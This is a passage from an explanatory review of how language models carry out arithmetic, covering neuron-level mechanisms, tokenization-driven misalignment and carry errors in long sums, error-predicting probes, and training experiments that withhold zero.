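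*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of a result, even in models that write the result as one token. Intervening on one group changed one digit and left the others alone. The paper interprets this as evidence that the rules are parts of a structured process. However, its groups are organised by digit, while those in Llama's layer 18 follow periods such as 2, 5 and 50, so the evidence doesn't yet establish what the structure is.

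Some of the disagreement may come from studying different models. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence is strongest for GPT-J, where removing rule neurons had a weaker effect than in Llama3-70B. They also note that the main neurons in Llama3-8B look different from those in GPT-J, and suspect that Llama's MLP design explains the difference. A GPT-J neuron adds up its inputs before it applies a threshold, so the constraint that Ameisen and colleagues describe applies to it. A Llama neuron multiplies two such sums, which lets it combine the operands in a single step.

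For addition, the two sides are most plausibly describing the same neurons at different scales. Single neurons respond to simple patterns, and many of them together approximate addition on a set of dials. The approximation is imperfect because some neurons fail to fire on problems that fit their rule. For multiplication and division, nobody has found a comparable procedure in these models, and the simple rules are the more complete account.

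### Numbers outside the trained range

The mechanisms described in the two accounts lead to different predictions about how a model handles unfamiliar numbers. Neither research team tested these predictions.

| Case | Separate rules | One procedure |
|---|---|---|
| New pair of familiar numbers | Usually correct, with errors where the rules are weak | Correct whenever the model represents both operands well |
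| Rare operand | Errors in some sums and not in others, depending on the partner and the result | A higher risk of error in every sum with that operand |
| Withheld number with its own token | Failure, because no rule has learned to respond to it | Failure, because the number has no position on the dials |
| Result larger than any in training | The last digit may be correct, but no rule covers the size | Correct only if the straight-line part of the helix continues in the same way |

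The two accounts make the same prediction about withheld numbers, so a failure there would not favour either. Their predictions differ most for rare operands. If 87 has a slightly wrong position on the dials, the model should be less accurate on both 87 + 5 and 87 + 40. If it uses separate rules instead, it might have strong neurons for results near 92 and weak ones for results near 127, and fail only on the second sum.

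The example neurons in Llama3-8B suggest that some rules would carry over to larger results. The neuron for sums with a 6 in the tens place also promotes 663 and 963, although no sum in the experiment could exceed 600. The neuron for sums in the 250s would probably help less, because the ten numbers it promotes most are all in that range. A model with such neurons could get the later digits of a large sum right but its size wrong. The Clock has a similar problem above 100, where its dials repeat and GPT-J's straight line breaks.

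Precisely stated rules can predict a model's errors. For example, *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes errors in sums of three or more numbers to models looking only one digit ahead for carries. The bag of heuristics and the Clock are not specified that precisely. They also cover only numbers that have their own token. For larger numbers, a model has to combine several tokens to represent each operand and write the answer in pieces, which Kantamneni and Tegmark point out requires additional algorithms.

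## Large models on long numbers: misaligned digits and missed carries

Many sums of single-token numbers could have occurred in training. Adding long numbers is closer to a test on unseen problems, because no corpus could contain more than a tiny share of such sums. When large models get these sums wrong, they have often misaligned the digits or made a mistake in a carry.

### More sums than any corpus could hold

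There are $9 \times 10^{d-1}$ whole numbers with $d$ digits, so the number of ordered pairs is

$$N(d) = (9 \times 10^{d-1})^2 = 81 \times 10^{2d-2}$$

There are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and $8.1 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers. A written sum of two ten-digit numbers takes at least 32 characters, so the 22.4-terabyte corpus in which Shao and colleagues counted digits could hold at most 700 billion such sums, even if it contained nothing else. That is fewer than one in 100 million of the possible pairs. A model has therefore almost certainly never seen a randomly chosen ten-digit addition problem. If the numbers have 15 digits, it has almost certainly never seen either of them, even on its own.

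This means that models can't be getting correct answers by recalling whole problems. The frequency of whole problems in the training data also can't predict errors, because it is zero for nearly every sum, easy or hard.

The pieces of a long number do recur, because tokenizers build all numbers from a small set of tokens. A tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of up to three digits needs only 1,110 number tokens, and one that gives each digit its own token needs ten. The frequency of these pieces could still matter if, for example, models add 500 more reliably than 587. But a random 60-digit number contains 20 three-digit chunks, so common and rare chunks tend to balance out. Chunk frequency would probably predict where in a sum an error occurs better than it would predict which sums go wrong.

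### Sums of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic*, published by Google researchers in February 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B on 10,000 sums. Newer models have since replaced all six. The researchers drew 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked "What is A + B? Write just the answer." This test is less strict than the single-token sums used to study GPT-J, because some of these models can reason in hidden text before they answer, and any model has to write a long result over several tokens.

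Accuracy dropped well below 100% in all six models as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of 20-digit sums wrong. Larger models generally did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate when it could run Python code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying the result.

The sum 527,461 + 312,246 = 839,707 can illustrate both common types of error:

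| | 100,000s | 10,000s | 1,000s | 100s | 10s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Second operand | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Column sum, with any carry | 8 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Digit of the answer | 8 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The tens column adds up to exactly 10, so it only just produces a carry, and the thousands column adds up to 9, so it only just doesn't. The researchers call both cases close carries. They make up about 20% of the columns in random sums. These wrong answers would count as errors of the two types:

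| Wrong answer | What happened |
|---|---|
| 839,607 | Close carry error: no carry out of the tens column |
| 849,707 | Close carry error: a carry out of the thousands column, which adds up to only 9 |
| 5,586,856 | Misalignment: the second operand is one place too far right (5,274,610 + 312,246) |
| 527,773,246 | Misalignment: the second operand is three places too far right (527,461,000 + 312,246) |

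An answer counted as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum of the operands after a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time. An error counted as a close carry error if the first wrong digit from the left was one too low and the column to its right summed to 10, or one too high and the column to its right summed to 9. If the first wrong digit were random, only about 2% of errors would qualify, because about a fifth of columns sum to 9 or 10 and only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits.

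The two types cover more than half of every model's errors:

| Model | Errors of the two types | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mainly misaligned the operands. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither type. Some models also often wrote far too many digits, sometimes thousands, and the researchers counted these answers separately.

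These labels describe the answers and don't show that the models add column by column. The answer 839,607 is off by 100, so it would also count among the multiple-of-ten errors that researchers found in GPT-J. A model that estimates the size of a sum with some noise would also fail most often at close carries, where a small error can change a digit.

### Misalignment and tokens

Misaligned operands are usually off by one token. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, whose tokens hold up to three digits, most often shifted an operand by three places. The Gemini models and Gemma, which have one digit per token, typically shifted an operand by one place.

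GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when a number's length was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a 30-digit number becomes ten tokens, and a 31-digit number becomes ten tokens plus one for the last digit. In all three models with three-digit tokens, the rate of misalignment rose and fell with a period of three digits. The researchers saw no such pattern in the three models with single-digit tokens.

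However, models that use single-digit tokens misaligned operands more often overall, so single-digit tokens are not clearly better. A 100-digit number takes up 100 positions with single-digit tokens but only 34 with three-digit ones, and the shorter sequence may be easier to keep track of. The researchers suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, but that mixing token lengths removes some of the benefit.

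Models that split numbers into tokens the same way can still make different errors. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong in multiplication, its digit still matched the correct one in parity (even or odd) 94% of the time, against about 45% expected by chance. Gemma, which also gives each digit its own token, did not show this pattern.

### The fourth digit in GPT-3.5

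In an earlier study, *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) changed the grouping of digits directly. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Both models group digits from the left by default, but inserting commas makes them group from the right. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

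One of their examples shows why the direction matters:

| Grouping | First operand | Second operand | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |
| From the right | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With grouping from the right, each answer token is the sum of the two chunks in the same position, so 302 + 529 gives 831 and 080 + 456 gives 536. With grouping from the left, the first chunks give 830 + 352 = 1,182, and a carry from 208 + 945 = 1,153 makes this 1,183. The first answer token is 118, so the second, 315, must combine the leftover 3 with the 15 from 1,153.

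This problem arises when the answer has more digits than either operand. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of such sums right when digits were grouped from the left. Apart from a few invalid answers, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. When the answer had the same number of digits as one of the operands, the model did about as well with grouping from the left as with grouping from the right.

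Singh and Strouse ruled out two other explanations for the benefit of commas. One was that models might be more familiar with numbers written with commas, but unusual separators such as # worked about as well. The other was that the extra tokens give a model more computation before it finishes the answer, but adding spaces, or commas that kept the grouping from the left, did not bring the same improvement.

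Researchers interpret the fixed position of GPT-3.5's errors as a sign that the model is following an algorithm. In cognitive science, an error that recurs in the same form suggests that a person is following a faulty procedure. If GPT-3.5 were loosely matching each sum to similar ones from training, its errors should be less regular.

The regular position of the errors is good evidence against loose matching of whole problems, but it could arise without a general method of addition. A model that had stored the sums of three-digit chunks, or held separate rules for them, could write 118 correctly and then fail on the second token, which needs digits from two chunk sums. The wrong digits follow no clear rule. If the model had missed a carry, the fourth digit would always be one too low, but the size of the error varied widely, and errors of one were only slightly more common. The 8.25% success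 rate is close to the 10% expected if the model guessed this digit. GPT-3.5 appears to have processed numbers chunk by chunk without a reliable way to write a token that spans two chunks.

The model could still regroup the digits when told to. After seeing examples that repeated the problem with commas before answering it, the model did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. The effect was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but stronger again in the later GPT-4 Turbo.

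This mechanism doesn't explain why GPT-5 does better on lengths divisible by three. About 60% of random sums of two equally long numbers are one digit longer than the numbers added, whatever their length, so answer tokens should span two chunks equally often at all lengths. The short token at the end of the operands must cause difficulty in some other way.

### Do common chunks attract errors?

Singh and Strouse also tested whether GPT-3.5 tends to replace a correct token with a more common one. They estimated frequency from the order in which tokens were added to the tokenizer's vocabulary, which runs roughly from common to rare, because OpenAI had not published the training text.

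Token frequency had at most a mild effect on which wrong answers the model gave. In 425 wrong answers with grouping from the left, the model chose a more common token than the correct one 56% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. When it was off by one, it chose the most common of the correct token and its two neighbours in 7 of 24 cases with grouping from the right and 17 of 53 with grouping from the left, about the one third expected by chance.

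This is evidence that models do not strongly favour common answers, but the order of tokens is only a rough measure of frequency, and the digit counts by Shao and colleagues suggested that newer open models do favour them.

Neither study shows whether rare chunks in the operands cause errors, which would be the closest equivalent to the counts for GPT-J. There are only a million ordered pairs of three-digit chunks, so researchers could count how often each pair occurs close together in an open corpus, then check whether models make more errors at the positions in a long sum where they have to add a rare pair. No published study appears to have done this.

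### Are carry errors random?

*AI-rithmetic* proposes that a model makes an error at each close carry with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, so it gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 2%, a model would solve 92% of sums with four close carries, which is typical for 20-digit numbers, and 74% of sums with fifteen, which is typical for 75-digit numbers.

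To test this, the researchers selected sums with exactly fifteen close carries and set $p$ for each model to match its overall error rate on them. They then counted how many close carries the model handled correctly before its first error. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly $i$ correct close carries before the first error is $p(1-p)^i$. The counts were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. The main exception was the last close carry, where several models made fewer errors than predicted.

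Individual errors could still be predictable despite this match. Suppose a model always missed the carry when a column adds 3 and 7, and never made any other carry error. Such columns appear at random places in random sums, so the errors would follow the same curve, even though anyone who knew the rule could predict every one. Giving a model the same sum many times, or sorting its errors by digit pair, would help distinguish fixed weaknesses from chance.

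The total number of carries is a poor guide to difficulty. Singh and Strouse found no trend in GPT-3.5's accuracy as this number rose. The model could still make frequent errors at close carries, because many carries are not close. For example, 9 + 8 = 17 is well above the 10 needed for a carry. With grouping from the right, the model also made only 25 errors in 1,300 sums, too few to reveal a weak trend. Of these errors, 24 were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would arrive. They may be missed or wrongly added carries, but Singh and Strouse did not check whether the next tokens added up to almost exactly 1,000.

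Results for Olmo 3 are also evidence against using the number of carries to measure difficulty. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that the model did best on sums in which a carry runs through every column, with 96.8% to 100% correct at three stages of post-training. It did worst on sums whose digits suggest carries but form no long chain, with 65.6% to 73.8% correct.

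Errors may also become more likely as the numbers get longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate per token fits their data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up over the length of a task. Their formula has two adjustable values, one for the amount of noise and one for the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, it becomes

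$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $a$ is accuracy, $c$ is the length of the task and $r$ is the amount of noise. For a model that solves 90% of 50-digit sums, a constant error rate predicts 81% at 100 digits, while this formula predicts 44%.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight repetitive tasks, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. Their result and the one for close carries can both be right, because the test with fifteen close carries compares positions within sums of similar length and doesn't show whether $p$ stays the same when the numbers get longer.

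### Results for 2026 models

Newer models add much longer numbers correctly when they can reason first. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten models on sums with up to 1,000 digits per operand, with 20 problems at each length. The table gives the number of correct answers for five of them, all with extended reasoning and a limit of 32,768 output tokens:

| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
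|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the low scores are due to the token limit rather than wrong arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of tokens on 17 of its 18 failures at 1,000 digits, and Gemini 4 Argon on 8 of its 11. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished all their answers, and their seven wrong sums had between 1 and 637 incorrect digits. A single wrong digit would fit a missed carry and hundreds a misalignment, but Mohsenvand did not classify the errors by cause. With only 20 problems per length and one attempt at each, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 86%.

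These results don't show how well the same models would add without reasoning first. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (August 2026) tested Gemini 3 with minimal and high reasoning on a mix of number tasks, including arithmetic, comparison and digit counting. High reasoning raised accuracy on longer operands from 63.4% to 85.0% but lowered it on shorter ones from 92.5% to 86.4%. It also used about 21 times as many tokens per request. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also did much worse on longer operands than on shorter ones, with GPT-5.4 scoring 40.2% instead of 76.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 50.0% instead of 82.2%. The scores combine many tasks, so they don't give the accuracy on addition alone.

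Mohsenvand also built a system that avoids both types of error. Ordinary software lines up the digits and passes one column at a time to a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which Mohsenvand fine-tuned for this task. The model receives only two digits and any carry, and writes the column's sum. Addition has 242 possible column inputs, including those with blank cells, and Mohsenvand found that the model got all of them right. This guarantees correct sums of any length as long as the software works properly, regardless of how often a long number occurs in training. The guarantee requires that the model receive only the current column. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length if each step can also read the earlier steps, as in ordinary written-out reasoning.

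## Predicting missed carries from a model's internal state

Nikankin and colleagues found only a slight difference in rule-neuron activity between the problems that Llama3-8B solved and those it failed. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had more success with carries in *The Shape of Addition*. They examined a model's internal state at each digit of its answers and derived a number that indicates where a carry is likely to go wrong. Anyone can calculate this number from the problem alone.

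### Wrong digits lie between clusters

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit per token from left to right, so it has to account for each carry before it reaches the column that produces it. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, for example, the columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. To write the 6, the model must add the 1 carried from the 14 to the 5. With three numbers, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2.

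Wen and colleagues recorded the model's internal state, the output of the last of its 36 layers, just before it wrote each digit. Each state is a list of 2,560 numbers. They stopped each run at the first wrong digit, so all the digits before each recorded state were correct. Most of their analysis concerns the fifth digit. They plotted the states in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar states close together.

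The map shows ten clusters, one for each possible output digit. Within a cluster, the states form three strands according to the true carry. The strands line up across clusters. If a column total ends in 3, the correct digit is 3, 4 or 5, depending on the carry, and the states for such totals form a path through the clusters for 3, 4 and 5. States that produce correct answers mostly lie well inside a cluster, while those that produce wrong answers lie in the gaps between neighbouring clusters. In a typical error, the state seems to encode the right column total but to fall between two carries.

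A flat map can distort distances, so the researchers also measured them in the full 2,560 dimensions. The states still followed the same order along each path, except where a path would go from 9 to 0. The clusters for those two digits are far apart, although they would be neighbours on the digit circles that Levy and Geva describe.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a state's position on a path affects the answer by pushing states towards the next cluster or back towards the previous one. They give four examples in which the column total ends in 3. The first column of the table shows the "carry potential", which is explained in the next part.

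| Carry potential | Correct digit | Model's digit | Push that changed the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 forwards |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | 0.1 backwards |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 forwards |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 backwards |

The two wrong answers needed smaller pushes than the two correct ones, as expected if the wrong answers were close to a boundary. These four examples illustrate the pattern but are too few to show how general it is.

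### Carry potential and noise

The carry potential of a position adds up the columns to its right, dividing each column total by the matching power of ten:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the total of the next column to the right, $r_2$ the total of the one after that, and so on, all without carries. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the potential is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. A quicker way to get the same result is to add the numbers formed by the digits to the right, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and divide by 100.

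Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this potential with some error and then rounds the estimate down to get the carry. They treat the error as normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model gets the carry wrong when the noise pushes its estimate across a whole number.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 and the problem is 123 + 431 + 241. The potential at the hundreds digit is 0.95, because 23 + 31 + 41 = 95. Noise of 0.05 or more, which is half a standard deviation, takes the estimate to 1 or above. This happens about 31% of the time, and the model then writes 8 instead of 7. In 110 + 420 + 220, the potential is 0.5, so an error would need noise of at least five standard deviations, which occurs less than once in a million cases.

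In general, if $\delta$ is the fractional part of the potential, the probability of an error is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term is the risk of a carry that is one too low, and the second the risk of one that is too high. The error rate should therefore peak at whole numbers and fall to a minimum halfway between them.

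### How well the curve fits

With $\sigma$ at about 0.05, the curve fits Qwen3-4B's error rates with an $R^2$ of 0.80. Similar curves fit the error rates of Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers ($\sigma$ about 0.05) and Google's Gemma-3-4B on ten-digit numbers ($\sigma$ about 0.07), both with an $R^2$ of about 0.7.

The $R^2$ of 0.80 measures how closely the formula's curve follows average error rates for positions grouped by carry potential, not the share of errors it predicts. The researchers also chose $\sigma$ to fit the same data, left out groups with few cases and counted only digits that were off by one. A stricter test would fix $\sigma$ in advance and forecast errors on new sums.

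Adding more numbers makes the model's estimate much noisier. The fitted $\sigma$ for Qwen3-4B rises from 0.05 with three operands to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. Putting these values into the formula gives the following error rates:

| Carry potential | Three operands | Four operands | Five operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 1.80 | 0% | 5% | 21% |
| 1.90 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
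| 1.95 | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| 1.99 | 42% | 47% | 48% |

With three operands, only positions close to a whole number are risky, but with five, every position is. The formula does not explain this increase. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention has to spread over more numbers, but they do not test this. The error rates follow a different pattern at the first and last digits of the answer.

A slightly wrong carry can't explain 48 (6.8%) of the 705 wrong digits at the fifth position, because they were off by more than one. An error of one could also come from a wrong column total. To check this, the researchers trained a probe to recover the full column total (0 to 27) from the model's state. The probe was right 89% of the time on a set in which half the model's digits were wrong. If all its failures fell on the wrong digits, up to 21% of those digits could have involved a wrong column total.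 The true share is probably lower, because a probe can fail even when the state contains the information. On the map, the errors where the probe failed to recover the total are scattered and follow no single path.

### What the state contains and how much it can repair

Wen and colleagues trained further probes on the last layer at the fifth digit:

| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model is about to write | 98.8% |
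| The last digit of the column total | 98.6% |
| The carry into the column | 96.8% |
| The correct digit | 94.9% |
| The carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model's digit is right | 82.4% |

The 94.9% score for the correct digit is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because a probe that only copied the model's own choice would also be right whenever the model is. The last probe's low score fits the map, which has no sharp border between right and wrong answers.

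Using the state to correct errors gives better evidence that it contains more than the model writes. The researchers' method reads the column total and the carry potential from the state and checks whether they agree with the model's digit. For example, if the column total ends in 3 and the estimated potential is 1.5, the digit should be 4, so if the model is about to write 5, the method replaces it with 4. When the estimate is within 0.1 of a whole number, the method accepts either carry, so it leaves most borderline digits alone.

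The method repaired 30% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits and left 98% of the correct ones unchanged. Without the tolerance of 0.1, it repaired 44% but made so many correct digits wrong that fewer sums were correct than before. The table compares the method with a simpler one, which replaces the model's digit with a probe's prediction of the correct digit. Each cell gives the share of correct digits, then the share of correct sums.

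| Model | No correction | Column total and carry potential | Probe for the correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% / 28.1% | 89.6% / 32.4% | 89.1% / 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.9% / 31.7% | 84.9% / 35.8% | 85.0% / 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.3% / 56.3% | 94.6% / 57.1% | 95.5% / 64.4% |

The simpler method does better on two of the three models. Wen and colleagues present their own method more as a test of the theory than as a practical tool. It helps locate the source of errors in Qwen3-4B, where the carry is less reliable than the column total. When they supplied the true carry and read only the column total from the model, 96.0% of digits were correct, compared with 90.5% when they supplied the true column total and read only the carry.

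### Could ordinary error analysis have found it?

The researchers saw that the model's internal states formed continuous paths, so they looked for a continuous quantity to explain them. The quantity they found depends only on the digits of the problem, so they can use it to predict missed carries without examining the model's internal states.

Much of the same pattern is visible in the answers alone. *AI-rithmetic* uses a coarser version of carry potential when it classes a carry as close if the column to the right adds up to 9 or 10. Multiplying the potential by ten and dropping the fraction gives that column's total, including any carry into it. In 527,461 + 312,246, the potential at the hundreds digit is 1.07, so the tens column adds up to 10. At the ten-thousands digit it is 0.9707, so the thousands column adds up to 9. A close carry is therefore any position with a potential from 0.9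 to just under 1.1. The Google researchers identified this range by sorting wrong answers, without examining any model's internal state.

Carry potential also ranks positions within the zone by how likely the model is to fail. The next column adds up to 9 at potentials of both 0.91 and 0.99, but the model should fail far more often at 0.99. Someone with enough wrong answers could also have found this gradient by checking whether digits further to the right affect the error rate. Studying the model's internals gave a reason to look for the gradient and evidence about its cause.

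*The Lookahead Limitation*, an earlier study of model internals, led to a different rule. It reports that when Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B are about to write the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, probes can read that digit accurately but the units digit less than 24% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models look only one column ahead. Under this rule, a model adding two numbers gets the carry right unless the next column's digits add up to exactly 9, in which case it guesses.

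The two rules often, but not always, agree. The table shows the predicted error rates for the hundreds digit, using Qwen3-4B's $\sigma$ of 0.05 for illustration.

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Carry potential | One-column rule | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 + 250 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 147 + 252 | 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 140 + 261 | 10 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |

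Comparing the first and last sums would separate the rules best, but neither study does this. In the tests of the one-column rule, Mistral and Gemma had trouble when the tens digits added to 9, whether or not a carry arrived from the units, but the results do not separate 0.90 from 0.99.

A model that followed the one-column rule and guessed whenever the next column's digits added up to 9 would get the first digit right 95% of the time, because 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9. The prediction rises to 97.4%, close to Gemma's 97.1% without a solved example, if all 19 possible column totals are assumed to be equally likely, but they are not. With one solved example, Gemma scored 98.0% and Mistral 97.5%. The models seem to do better than guessing when the digits add up to 9, which suggests that they get some information from beyond the next column.

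### Random errors that are still predictable

According to *AI-rithmetic*, carry errors in long sums appear to occur independently, with the same probability at every close carry. The same data can also fit an error rate that depends on carry potential, although the two descriptions seem to conflict.

Suppose a model gets 2% of close carries wrong on average. The noise model produces this average if $\sigma$ is about 0.005. Almost all the errors then come from the tenth of close carries with a potential within 0.01 of 1, where the model fails about 20% of the time. On the other nine tenths, it fails about once in 2,000. In random sums, the high-risk positions are spread over the whole length, so the risk would look roughly constant at 2% to someone who counts only close carries. Calculating the potential would show which few positions to check. Sorting the existing answers by carry potential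 would show whether the large models behave this way.

Wen and colleagues use "noise" to mean everything about a problem that affects the model's estimate but isn't part of the carry potential, such as the particular digits or how well the model represents them. It doesn't mean variation between runs, since the model always chose its highest-scoring token and should therefore give the same answer to the same prompt each time. Some of the noise may turn out to be predictable as well. How often a number or digit pair occurs in the training text might help predict it, but the study did not test this.

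Exact independence is also unlikely because error-prone positions tend to occur together. A potential very close to 1 usually means that several neighbouring columns are borderline, as in a run of nines. The Google researchers counted how many close carries a model handles before its first error, which would not easily reveal such groups.

Multiplication errors also seem to become more regular in larger models. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested seven Qwen2.5 models on products up to 99 × 99. The model with 1.5 billion parameters gave 42 for 1 × 21. The one with 32 billion made no mistakes until 34 × 29, for which it gave 1,006 instead of 986, an error a person might make by mishandling a carry. The correlation between accuracy and frequency in the web corpus C4 fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the two largest. Sato interprets this as a shift from memorisation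 to calculation. However, the two largest models got 98.6% of products right, and having only about 140 errors each limits how strong the correlation could be.

### Detecting errors before the answer appears

A probe can also be trained to predict errors directly, without a theory of what causes them. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) did this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using Gemma 2 2B and sums of two three-digit numbers. Their probes read the model's internal state at the equals sign, before it had written any of the answer, and predicted whether the answer's first digit would be right. In the later layers, most of the probes were more than 90% accurate, and some approached 95%. In the early layers, they did no better than chance.

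Half the answers in the test set were wrong, but the model normally gets only about 1% of these sums wrong. At that rate, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both right and wrong answers would raise about five false alarms for every real error it caught. It could still help decide which answers to check with a calculator.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the detectors work in other settings:

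| Test | Detector trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems with each step written as an equation | Three-digit sums | About 85% |
| Word problems with steps in free text | Sums of three- to five-digit numbers | 72% at best |
| Three-digit sums in Phi-3, a Microsoft model | The same task in Phi-3 | Over 90% |

Only the first two rows show a detector working on a kind of problem it was not trained on. The researchers trained new detectors for Phi-3, so that result shows that the method works on another model, but not that a detector trained on one model works on another. Detectors for operands of up to five digits also worked well, but their training data covered that range, so the result does not show that they work on larger numbers than those they were trained on.

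There is some evidence that probes can read individual numbers missing from their own training data. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, wave-based probes did this for numbers below 1,000, with accuracy above 80% at nearly every layer across six models. The language models themselves had seen these numbers, though. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did poorly on numbers in ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both. This poor transfer may help explain why the error detectors lost accuracy on free-text steps.

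Detecting a wrong answer doesn't guarantee that the model can fix it. When Sun and colleagues prompted Gemma to redo the steps that a detector had flagged, it corrected at most 11.8% of the real errors. When Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a similar prompt, the share of correct digits fell from 86.3% to 79.9%.

For numbers beyond a model's training range, the model's internal state may not contain the correct answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on arithmetic. Probes at the answer position could read the last digit of each operand but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. In the same study, making numerical information easier to read inside a model was not enough for it to add longer numbers reliably. A detector that compares the model's answer with a correct one elsewhere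 in its state would not work if the state contained no correct answer. Carry potential can still be calculated for numbers of any length, but a forecast also requires $\sigma$, which would have to be estimated from the model's answers at that length.

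## Changing the training data, and how frequency could shape the mechanism

In GPT-J, accuracy rises with a number's frequency in the training data, but rare numbers also tend to be larger and harder to multiply by. An experiment can separate frequency from difficulty by changing how often a number appears in the training data while keeping the arithmetic the same. The most extreme version withholds a number completely.

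### Arithmetic without zero

Princeton researchers did this with zero in *Nothing from Something*. They generated 10,000 training problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, each with two to four single-digit numbers, and left out every problem that contained a zero or had zero as its answer. They used 1,000 of these excluded problems as the test set. Each digit had its own token.

The training problems still included answers such as 10 and 20, so the models learned to write the digit 0, which made up 2.5% of the tokens they were trained to predict. But none of the problems used zero as a number to add or subtract.

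Some psychologists think that language helps children to learn number concepts, so the researchers also varied what the models had read beforehand:

| Model | Parameters | Text read before the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 800,000 | None |
| GPT-2 size | 124 million | None |
| GPT-2 size | 124 million | Web text with almost all numerals and symbols filtered out |
| GPT-2 size | 124 million | The same amount of unfiltered web text |

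To filter the text, the researchers spelled out numbers below a million, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent". They then dropped any document that still contained symbols such as + or =, with an exception for common date and time formats. This left 45.1% of the documents. A model trained on them could learn words such as "zero" and "nothing" but would have seen hardly any written arithmetic.

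None of the four models learned to calculate with zero. Over 50,000 training steps, their accuracy on new problems without zero rose and levelled off, but their accuracy on problems with zero did not visibly improve. The researchers plot these accuracies without giving exact figures. They also tried Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, whose pretraining data included zero, and gave them new tokens for all digits and signs. These larger models also failed.

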